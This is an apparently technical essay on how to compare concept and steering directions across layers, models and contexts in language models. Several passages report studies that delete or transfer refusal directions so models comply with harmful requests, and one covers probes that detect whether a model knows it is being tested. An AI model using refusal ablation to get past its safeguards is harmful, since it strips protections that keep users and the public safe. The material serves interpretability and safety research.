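As with any change of coordinates, probe weights transform differently from activation differences. W maps a difference of means from the first layer to the second, while Wᵀ maps probe weights from the second layer back to the first. The distinction makes no practical difference when W is a rotation, but when W is fitted by ridge regression, mapping probe weights forward through W can give a poor probe even if W predicts the activations perfectly.

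### Testing a map on concepts it hasn't seen

Gangloff used a map that preserves lengths and angles and tested it on held-out concepts. This test shows how much of the drift is shared across concepts. The map also helped between adjacent layers, even though the vectors there were already close.

| Layers apart | Cosine without the map | Cosine with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
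| 4 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

For layers four apart, the map reduced the typical angle between directions from 38°–55° to 24°–38°. The remaining angle may come from errors in the fit, from stretching that a rotation can't reproduce, or from changes specific to one concept.

We can compute the earlier directions from one half of the texts and the later directions from the other half, so that noise shared between the layers doesn't inflate these cosines. This will lower the cosines, so we should judge them against the agreement between the two halves at a single layer.

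### How a map can create agreement

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied maps between different models, but the same problems arise between layers. They transferred refusal directions between Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention, and transformers such as Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a ridge map on both models' activations for the same harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it to one model's refusal direction.

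A high cosine between a mapped refusal direction and the other model's refusal direction does not by itself show that the models share it. When Bosco and Srinivasan sent random directions through the ridge map, some had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. They attribute this to the map's bias towards that direction.

The singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches the space along different directions, show how this can happen. If σ₁ is the largest, the typical cosine between a mapped random direction and the output direction that W favours most is about

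σ₁ / √(σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

For a rotation, all the singular values are 1, so the formula gives the usual chance level of 1/√d. If one output direction accounts for a quarter of the sum, the typical cosine is 0.5. Fitting a map on harmful and harmless prompts makes it likely that this favoured direction separates the two classes, as the refusal direction does.

A rotation removes this bias, but Procrustes fits it by minimising squared error, so coordinates with high variance dominate the fit. With raw activations, the refusal directions of Llama and Mistral reached cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's after rotation. When Bosco and Srinivasan first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation, both cosines rose to about 0.998. These higher values don't prove much on their own, because the prompts used to fit the rotation contained the contrast that defines the direction.

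### Controls for a fitted map

The most direct control is to leave the concept out of the data used to fit the map. Bosco and Srinivasan did this in part by excluding one category of harmful prompts at a time. On the hardest category, discrimination, a probe transferred by the rotation had an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of a probe trained in the target model. Both probes were trained on other kinds of harm, so this tests transfer to a new category, not to a new concept. Gangloff's test is stricter in that respect. Fitting the map on neutral text would also keep the concept from influencing it.

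To test whether the map depends on matching the right texts, we can refit it with each source activation paired with the target activation for a different prompt. In Bosco and Srinivasan's data, this shuffle lowered the ridge map's held-out cosine from 0.95 to 0.17. With a rotation as the map, the transferred harm probe's AUROC fell from almost 1 to 0.33. However, shuffling across all prompts also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones. A stricter test would shuffle only within each class. If the map still transferred the direction, it would have needed only the class labels, not a finer match between the two spaces.

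Sending random source directions through the same map shows how much agreement the map produces even for unrelated directions. If they reach a cosine of 0.5, then 0.6 for a real direction is weak evidence of a match. For their intervention test, Bosco and Srinivasan removed the part of each mapped random direction that lay along the target model's refusal direction. They then deleted directions from Falcon-Mamba's activations and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. It complied 44% to 45% of the time for refusal directions carried over by the rotation, 41.5% for its own refusal direction and 9% for the random control. These results are much stronger evidence than the cosine.

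For comparing two layers of one model, pseudo-concepts are a better control than random vectors because they lie where the activations vary. If a map predicts pseudo-concepts as accurately as it predicts real concepts left out of the fit, it describes how the whole space changes between the layers. A concept that the map predicts much worse than others of similar reliability is a good candidate for one that the model has changed separately.

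## What goes wrong when directions are compared across positions and contexts?

A difference-of-means direction reflects everything that differs on average between the texts with a concept and the texts without it. If the angry examples are also shorter than the neutral ones, the anger direction also includes length. Two directions can therefore have a high cosine because their texts share a feature such as length, wording or answer format. One concept can also seem to have two directions because the texts used to compute them were different.

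Suppose putting a text into multiple-choice format shifts its activation by a vector f. If a share p₊ of the positive texts and a share p₋ of the negative texts have this format, it adds (p₊ − p₋)f to the concept direction. The format adds nothing if it is equally common in both classes, and all of f if every positive text and no negative text has it.

If two unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the format adds the same vector of length 1, perpendicular to both, to each direction, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. The cosine for a single concept in two contexts can fall from 1 to 0.5 if a different feature adds a vector of length 1 in each context, and the added vectors are perpendicular to the concept's direction and to each other. Unrelated concepts and identical ones then get the same score, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't change it.

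An uneven mix of topics can greatly increase the cosine between concept vectors. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an experiment with ten concepts in which about 90% of the texts came from one of five topic groups. Vectors centered on the overall mean then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Two vectors that each had this cosine with the same topic direction would have a cosine of 0.849², or 0.72, with each other, even if they had nothing else in common. The skew also lowered the vectors' steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583.

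Changing the format of prompts can also make a probe mislabel almost all of them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. One trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat messages. But when another model rewrote chat messages as benchmark-style questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect.

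Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests, so format no longer determined its labels. But all the non-test prompts came from one collection of chats and the test prompts came from other datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources.

### Building directions from separate sources

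A split-half test can't detect the influence of anything both halves share, such as speakers or templates. Most of Zeng and colleagues' text and image vectors have split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but the cosines would be just as high if a shared template produced the vectors. To test for this, we have to use different speakers or templates in each half.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* measures emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The study used 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers. It computed each direction by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean for that emotion. It then rebuilt every direction from five of the speakers and compared it with the directions from the other five.

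Cosines between different emotions were about a third lower than when all ten speakers contributed to both directions. Anger's cosine with itself (0.65) was barely higher than its cosine with surprise (0.60), and for happiness the gap was even smaller (0.60 and 0.59). Only sadness was clearly distinct, with a cosine 0.58 higher with itself than with any other emotion.

The study attributes the missing third to speaker identity. If each speaker contributes equally to the emotional and neutral recordings, their usual voice cancels in the subtraction, so the shared part probably comes from how they perform. For example, a speaker who reads neutral sentences in an unusually flat voice shifts all the emotion directions in the same way. Each half also has fewer recordings, which adds noise and lowers the cosines, so speaker identity may account for somewhat less than a third.

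The remaining similarity is real but depends on the neutral baseline. If we correct for the imperfect agreement between speaker groups, the cosine between anger and surprise is roughly 0.94. Yet at the same layer, a probe distinguished anger from surprise with 88% accuracy on speakers absent from its training data. The model therefore represents the difference between the two emotions, but this difference is small compared with what separates both from neutral speech. Steering with the anger direction reflected this overlap, producing speech that an emotion classifier gave a higher probability of being happy (0.33) than angry (0.18).

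Removing the shared component also biases the similarity measure. It changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56, which is close to the −0.5 that centering gives between each pair of any three equally distant concepts. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites.

For text, Scherbakov and colleagues compared neighbouring concepts across halves of their stories. This keeps shared noise from raising the similarity, but it doesn't remove patterns introduced by the two language models that wrote the stories.

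### Matching each text with a control

Another approach is to pair every text with a control that has the same topic and wording but lacks the concept. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used this design to test whether models refuse in the same way when they lack knowledge and when a request is unsafe. They built 213 sets of four prompts. In one of their worked examples, all four prompts ask for a phone number:

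| Reason for refusing | Prompt the model should refuse | Control it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A private resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues first compared the activations themselves. In Llama-3-8B, the two kinds of refusal prompt had a cosine of 0.90, while the two kinds of control had a cosine of 0.94. The controls were also more similar than the refusals at every layer of all six models. This is what we would expect if shared templates explained the similarity between the refusals, because the controls share the templates without sharing a refusal. Son and colleagues conclude instead that templates don't explain it. The raw cosine of 0.90 is therefore no evidence of a common refusal mechanism.

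Subtracting each control's activations from those of its refusal prompt gives better evidence because it cancels most of the template's effect. The mean differences for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. In Qwen3.5-9B, the cosine was 0.76 on a separate set of 125 examples, compared with 0.78 on the original prompts.

But subtraction can't remove a feature that changes together with the concept. In the example above, both edits replace a person with an institution, and the instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both kinds. So some of the 0.70 to 0.79 may reflect the change from a person to an institution. Controls that ask about people whose numbers are public would test this.

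Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a specific part. They scaled both directions to length 1, took the direction halfway between them as the shared one, and measured how much of each original lay along it. If the original cosine is c, the lengths of the two parts are

shared part = √((1 + c)/2), specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

Cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 give 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific part, which match the reported values. The split therefore adds no information beyond the cosine. It also makes the overlap look larger, because two perpendicular directions would still have a "shared" part of 0.71.

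Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether probes transfer equally well both ways. Probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Some of this gap could come from the probes' thresholds rather than their directions.

### Reading the wrong position or layer

A model may also represent a concept at different positions in the prompt depending on the context. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on single true or false statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same closing sentence to every prompt, asking the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation, improved the results considerably.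 The information was evidently available to the model, but not in the expected form at the end of the original prompts.

Comparing directions at only one layer can mislead in the same way. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and computed refusal directions in Qwen2.5-14B. At layer 30 and the fourth-from-last token, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. Across all layers and the last five token positions, however, similarity with English peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik, so the cosine at layer 30 alone isn't enough to conclude that the languages have unrelated refusal directions.

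Deleting the English direction also raised the model's compliance with harmful Bashkir prompts from 88% to 98%, so the direction affected refusals in Bashkir even though the cosine was near zero.

The model originally complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir, and its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts much less clearly than in English. The Bashkir direction may therefore be mostly noise at layer 30, which would be another explanation for that cosine. A split-half cosine would help to distinguish a noisy direction from a different one.

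The later peak is also ambiguous. Ivanova compared the languages only at matching layers, so the result shows that their directions agree more in layers 35 to 40. It doesn't show that the Bashkir direction at layer 38 matches the English direction at layer 30. To test whether Bashkir lags behind English, we would need to compare every Bashkir layer with every English layer, allowing for how any direction drifts between layers.

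### Reporting the whole grid

Ivanova's grid has 48 layers and five positions, or 240 cells. Reporting only one cell can miss a similarity elsewhere in the grid, but choosing the cell with the highest cosine can make the directions look more similar than they are. Suppose the true cosine is 0.3 in every cell and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of ten independent estimates averages about 0.45, and the highest of 240 averages about 0.58. The bias would be smaller in a real grid of this size because neighbouring cells resemble each other.

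Unrelated directions can also have large cosines by chance at these positions. Reblitz-Richardson found an effective dimension of about 9 just before the answer in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When directions are spread evenly over nine dimensions, about 7% of unrelated pairs have a cosine above 0.5, so one high value wouldn't be surprising.

The effect of selection varies between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, chose the best layer on separate validation data instead of the test data. This lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate layer no longer beat the model's output. By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* chose directions on one set of texts and measured them on another, and the best layer changed in only one case, with an AUROC difference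 of 0.002. Both results fit *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of experiments with several treatments, which finds the largest bias when samples are small, noise is high and the options are nearly tied.

How researchers choose a layer can also determine which directions look related. Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors for the same hint from different question sets, each at its own selected layer. Some had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but one question set's vector came from layer 3 and aligned with none of them. We can't tell from this whether the questions or the layer caused the difference.

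A more informative report would

1. choose the main cell in advance, or on texts that the comparison doesn't use;
2. show the signed cosine for every layer and position, with the chosen cell marked;
3. give the split-half cosine and the chance level for each cell;
4. compare any reported maximum with the maxima of the same grid after shuffling the labels.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the first rule by selecting the probe's layer through cross-validation on the training data, so the choice can't favour the evaluation sets. Son and colleagues chose the layer with the highest cosine and reported that cosine, so their values of 0.70 to 0.79 are maxima across layers. The cosine stays high in later layers, which suggests that the bias is modest.

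They describe their significance test as only a diagnostic for this reason, but it has a bigger problem. The test randomly swaps the knowledge and safety labels within each set of four prompts, so both shuffled directions are mixtures of the two kinds of refusal. We expect these mixtures to be more alike than the original directions, so the test can't show that the original alignment exceeds chance.

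### The best direction in one context

Even with matched texts and a well-chosen layer, a concept direction is an average over contexts. The direction that would most strengthen the concept in one sentence can be quite different from that average. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed such sentence-specific directions for 50 concepts in four language models.

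They began by listing the tokens that appeared in texts expressing a concept but never in neutral texts. For a given activation, they used the model's derivatives to calculate how a small step in any direction would change the score of every token. They then looked for the step whose changes correlated most strongly with the list, weighting each token by its current probability. Let r be the list, with 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for the others, and let J be the matrix of derivatives. The best direction is approximately proportional to

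(JᵀFJ + λI)⁻¹ JᵀFr, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p contains the token probabilities, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

For each concept, they repeated this in eight neutral contexts, at up to 16 token positions in each. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. The directions became more similar in later layers, but their cosines stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

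A common direction can still be useful. Averaging directions from many contexts largely cancels the parts specific to each context and keeps the common part. If many directions of length 1 all have a cosine of c with each other, their average has a cosine of about √c with each of them. For c = 0.2, this is 0.45, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically gives about 0.016. In the steering tests, a single difference-of-means direction per concept and layer often worked about as well as the probes Shafran and Geva designed to steer better.

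The low cosines probably also overstate how much the concept changes. The inverse in the formula magnifies directions that barely affect the model's output, much as Fisher's discriminant magnifies directions in which activations barely vary. Two of these best directions can therefore differ mostly in ways that barely affect the output in their own contexts.

Shafran and Geva tested whether the directions were interchangeable by using the best direction from one context in another. The transferred direction's correlation with the concept's tokens was less than 10% of that of the new context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. So a direction tuned to one context transfers poorly, but the test doesn't measure how well a direction tuned to many contexts at once would do.

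The effect of a fixed direction can vary even within one prompt. Shafran and Geva give an example in which box A is blue, box B is green and the model has to give the colour of box A. They added a direction for "green" at different tokens. The resulting changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the concept's tokens at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token. The predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large at "green", although the output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the last token.

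## Can nearly perpendicular directions do the same work, and similar ones different work?

The cosine between two steering vectors compares their coordinates, but their effects depend on how later layers process them. If part of a vector has no effect on those layers, two vectors can be nearly perpendicular and have the same effect, or nearly parallel and have opposite effects. Both cases are easy to construct with simple algebra but harder to demonstrate in a real model, because finding no difference between two vectors' effects means little unless each vector has a clear effect.

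### When the output ignores part of a vector

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activation at one layer. Adding a short vector v to the activation changes the outputs by about Jv. If u is a vector for which Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v and v + u have the same effect to a first approximation. The vectors u with this property make up the null space of J.

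Suppose activations have two coordinates and only the first affects the output. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) then have identical effects, even though the cosine between them is 1/√101, or about 0.10. The vectors (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, but opposite effects.

This assumes we add each vector at its original length. If we scale both to length 1, as many studies do, (1, 10) has a tenth of v's effect.

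The argument also depends on the rank of J, because the null space has d − rank(J) dimensions. Most language models have more tokens in their vocabulary than coordinates in an activation, so J can have rank d. In that case every direction has some effect on the output, though many may have very little. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are interchangeable in general only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt. Even a vector that has no effect on the next token can change later ones, because attention at later positions uses the steered activation.

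Finally, the first-order approximation requires a small steering strength, because its error grows roughly with the square of the strength. Normalisation alone can make it inaccurate when u is long. If an activation has length 50 and we add a perpendicular u of the same length, the total length rises by a factor of 1.41. Dividing by the new length then shrinks everything else in the activation by 29%, including whatever v added.

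### Does adding a perpendicular vector change nothing?

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the null-space argument to claim that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that we can't determine from a model's outputs which of many equivalent vectors represents the concept. They tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. Separate classifiers then scored how strongly the generated text showed the trait.

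They compared the scores for v with those for v + r, where r is a random vector perpendicular to v. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

But v + r still contains v, so we would expect similar outputs. The cosine between v and v + r is 0.71 if r is as long as v and higher if r is shorter, so the experiment compares vectors at most 45° apart unless r is longer than v.

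It also matters whether v had a clear effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably change the model's behaviour and plot the scores at several strengths, but they give no effect size for v compared with no steering. If v hardly changed politeness, then v, v + r and no steering would all count as equivalent.

Their other comparison makes this worry more serious. They replaced v with the first principal component of the activations, which had cosines of −0.54 to 0.32 with v, and found differences of at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the difference was only 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if this component made texts more positive, the software could just as easily have returned the opposite vector, which should make them more negative. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed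 the sentiment scores much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far each vector moves the logits, the model's raw scores for the next token, this time with r as long as v. A vector in the null space would not move the logits at all, but adding r to v moved them 85% to 105% as far as v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

The paper instead emphasises that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further than adding r did. We would expect this too, because replacing v both removes it and adds something else. If v and r have equally large but unrelated effects, adding r should move the logits 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as replacing v does. In Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73.

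Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by counting the directions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 139, and treated the rest of the space as having no effect on the output. But the model may respond strongly to a vector along which its activations rarely vary, and activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the remaining space matches the null space of J.

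The paper's broader warning that behaviour alone doesn't identify a single vector is still sound. Steering vectors trained from different random seeds can also differ greatly while producing the same behaviour. But the experiments don't show that most perpendicular vectors have no effect.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that write code

A 2024 experiment with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a width of 2,048, produced more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make the model write code. The first vector, added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python even when it would normally refuse. The experimenter then repeatedly used gradient descent to find a new vector that was perpendicular to all the previous ones but gave the same average activations at layer 16.

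For roughly the first 700 vectors, the next-token probabilities on the test prompt were close to those under the original vector. The effect also carried over to other prompts. But the original vector had a length of 7, and the new ones were about 20 long. When the experimenter scaled some of them down to 7, they stopped working.

All of these vectors might share a small component along one code direction, c. The squared cosines between c and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 or more with c. If 800 vectors share the component equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then shift the activation by up to 0.7 along c. The original vector could produce the same shift with a cosine of 0.1.

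This is geometrically possible, but 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance at this width. If the shift along c were all that mattered, about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, which would be easy to check.

Alternatively, the layers after the intervention may turn quite different inputs into the same result. For example, each vector might make the model output a different word that is common in programs, and the model would then continue with code. The training target at layer 16 directly rewards such convergence. The vectors are also so long that they could be pushing activations far outside their normal range.

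Averages of n code vectors made the model write code once they were multiplied by √n to restore their original length. Without this rescaling, the model refused as usual with the average of the first 20 vectors. That seemed to rule out a shared component, since an average should keep any component the vectors share. But averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 therefore has a length of only 4.5, and individual vectors had already failed at 7.

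The reply shows that the code vectors can be combined, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the linear explanation. If only the shift along c mattered, the short average would have worked too, because its shift along c is the average of the individual shifts. It would also have worked if every vector gave the same Jv, as in the null-space argument, because their average would give that Jv as well. Its failure suggests that the model responds nonlinearly at these strengths and that the vectors converge somewhere in the later layers.

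### Vectors trained for the same purpose

Nguyen and colleagues also report nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects, in their work on steering models to admit that they used a hint. They built vectors in four ways, two using differences of means and two using gradient descent towards chosen responses. On MMLU exam questions, all four increased how often Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint, by 24 to 28 percentage points. The cosines between the two types of vector were at most 0.04 in absolute value.

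But the cosines come from vectors built on a different set of questions, GPQA. There, the difference-of-means vector raised the rate by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. So the comparison doesn't yet give us two perpendicular vectors that are both clearly effective.

A low cosine can also arise because two interventions spread their effect across layers differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering vectors trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt. Vectors trained for one layer alone were nearly perpendicular to vectors for the same layer trained jointly with vectors at all other layers. A vector trained alone has to produce the whole effect that jointly trained vectors produce together, so the cosine compares a complete intervention with part of another.

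Perpendicular replacements don't always work as well as the original vectors. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors that improve a model's performance at mathematics. They then trained two more that had to be perpendicular to the originals at layers 14 and 15, but neither performed as well.

### Eleven refusal directions and one apparent effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether each reason a model refuses requests has its own direction. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, such as for hate speech, while others contained requests that were incomplete, that were beyond the model's abilities or that assumed it was human.

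In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. With only 32 prompts per class, noise probably lowers these values, but most of the directions were computed by subtracting harmless prompts from the same pool, which raises them.

Joad and colleagues then steered the model on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that it refused half of each group without steering. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on the prompts it should refuse and 93% on the harmless ones. They conclude that all the directions act as a single control that makes the model refuse more often, whether or not it should.

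At these strengths the model refuses nearly every prompt, so even a much more powerful direction could hardly score higher. At lower strengths the trade-off was still similar, although refusals rose somewhat more slowly for the directions unrelated to safety. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in the other two models. When steered with it, Llama-3-8B refused 65% of the first group and 70% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen-7B refused 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering.

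The wording of the refusals differed too. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests made the model briefly express confusion, while steering with the safety directions made it mention harm or illegality. Whether these directions have the same effect therefore depends on whether we measure the number of refusals or compare their wording.

Removing the directions from the running model revealed larger differences. In Qwen, the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model now answered ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on the direction removed. In Gemma, the share was never above 14.1%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets raised the share to 87% in Qwen and 81% in Gemma.

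A short calculation suggests why directions can look interchangeable when we add them but not when we remove them. Suppose refusal depends on a direction m, and we use a direction r whose cosine with m is c. When steering, we can compensate for a low c by adding more of r, but we can't make a similar adjustment when removing r. Deleting the component along r reduces a shift along m by only a fraction c², so a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75% of the shift in place. The mixed direction is probably closer to m because it averages out much of what is specific to each set.

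### Reading a concept and writing its name

Two directions for the same concept can also have different functions. Gangloff distinguishes a reading vector, the usual difference-of-means concept vector, from a writing vector, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output the concept's name. The writing vector points along Jᵀγ, where J is now the average Jacobian from a given layer to the final activation, and γ is the name's output vector after scaling by the final normalisation's gains.

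Adding a vector v raises the score of the name by about γᵀJv, which equals the dot product of v with the writing vector Jᵀγ. For vectors of a fixed length, the cosine with the writing vector therefore predicts the first-order effect on the name. The cosine between two ordinary steering vectors does not predict this effect.

Gangloff measured the cosines between reading and writing vectors in two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For mathematical concepts with single-token names, the median was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, about the size of a typical chance cosine. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. At a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, a reading vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before it reaches that strength. For emotions, the reading vector needs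 11 to 18 times the strength.

Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much each vector raised their probability. The writing vector typically put the concept's name first. In the smaller model, the reading vector put emotion names at a median rank of 46 to 60 and technical mathematical names at 1,500 to 3,800. Many of the mathematical names have several tokens, so he used the first token as a stand-in. Among mathematical concepts, a higher cosine between the reading and writing vectors correlated with a better rank, with rank correlations of −0.75 and −0.85 in the two models.

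The reading vectors still separated texts about a concept from other texts, with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 over most layers. A direction can thus detect a concept moderately well but do almost nothing to make the model write the concept's name. Writing the name is a narrow test of expressing a concept, but a broader test gave a similar result. When Gangloff added the vector for a general concept to texts about a more specific one, the general concept's name appeared more often, but a language model judge didn't rate the texts as more about that concept.

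Agreement between two reading vectors also doesn't show that either can steer the model. In Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors for the same hint, built from each of three question sets and from all three combined. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with the vectors had little or no effect on how often the model mentioned the hint.

### Testing what two directions have in common

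In their risk-taking study, Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models and measured both the models' behaviour in two gambling games and their answers to questionnaires. Directions built from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed behaviour clearly more than random directions did. Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaire answers. The two groups of directions are nearly perpendicular, so in this study a low cosine similarity did go with different effects.

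We can test whether an effect depends on a shared component by removing that component from the steering vector before adding the vector. For a steering vector v and a shared direction q of length 1, the edited vector is v − (v · q)q. Kocielnik and colleagues measured effects on behaviour and on questionnaire answers, and for each they removed all the directions that mainly affect the other. After this removal, directions from task instructions had 97% of their original effect on behaviour and 102% of their original effect on questionnaire answers. Directions from the model's own choices had 92% of their original effect on behaviour.

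This removal barely changed the vectors, because the directions were already nearly perpendicular. But a small overlap can still account for all of a vector's effect, which the cosine can't show. In the earlier example, removing the first coordinate from (1, 10) takes away only 1% of the vector's squared length but all of its effect. The high percentages rule out a small overlap of this kind as the main cause.

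Removing one direction at a time can miss what several directions have in common. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving people kept an average of 72% of their effect on questionnaire answers when one other family of directions that change the answers was removed. They kept only 7% when all the other families were removed together.

An effect that survives can also have a superficial cause. Some of the task instructions told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the vectors derived from them may simply favour large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the vectors. The vectors from task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for those from the model's own choices. No list of such cues can be complete, so others could explain some of the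 remaining effect.

A stronger test removes the other directions from the model's activations at every layer and token position as the model runs. This also removes components along those directions that later layers create after the vector is added. The table shows how much of the vector's effect remained after removing another family of directions that changes the same output.

| Source of the direction | Effect on | Kept after editing the vector | Kept after editing the running model |
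|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Model's own choices | Behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | Questionnaire answers | 72% | 38% |
| General personality profiles | Questionnaire answers | 76% | 32% |

The larger losses suggest that directions can be separate where we add them but still depend on some of the same later computation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions can weaken the other in later layers.

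But this test can't distinguish a shared representation of risk from a shared mechanism for giving answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted the twelve cue directions from the running model, steering no longer changed the questionnaire answers, while deleting random directions left 99% of steering's effect. Deleting the cue directions also changed the model's answers without any steering, so the deletion may have damaged the model's ability to respond.

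Removing a direction can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that become broadly harmful after further training on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found cosines mostly above 0.8 between the "misalignment" directions of such models. The newer paper reports low and sometimes negative cosines between the directions of models trained on code and those of models trained on advice or conversation. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less harmful, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made it more harmful. In this case, the low cosines were a good reason not to treat the directions as interchangeable.

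We can also compare the changes that two vectors cause in later layers. When Sinii and colleagues added their mathematics vectors at any layer before the last in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average shifts in the final activations had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, even though the shifts hardly align with the vectors trained at the layers in between. This is good evidence that different vectors can converge on a similar output, but it doesn't show that they do so in the same way. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the agreement comes from the later layers.

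The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others, although the vector accounted for more than half of the accuracy gain from full training. It worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without any steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.
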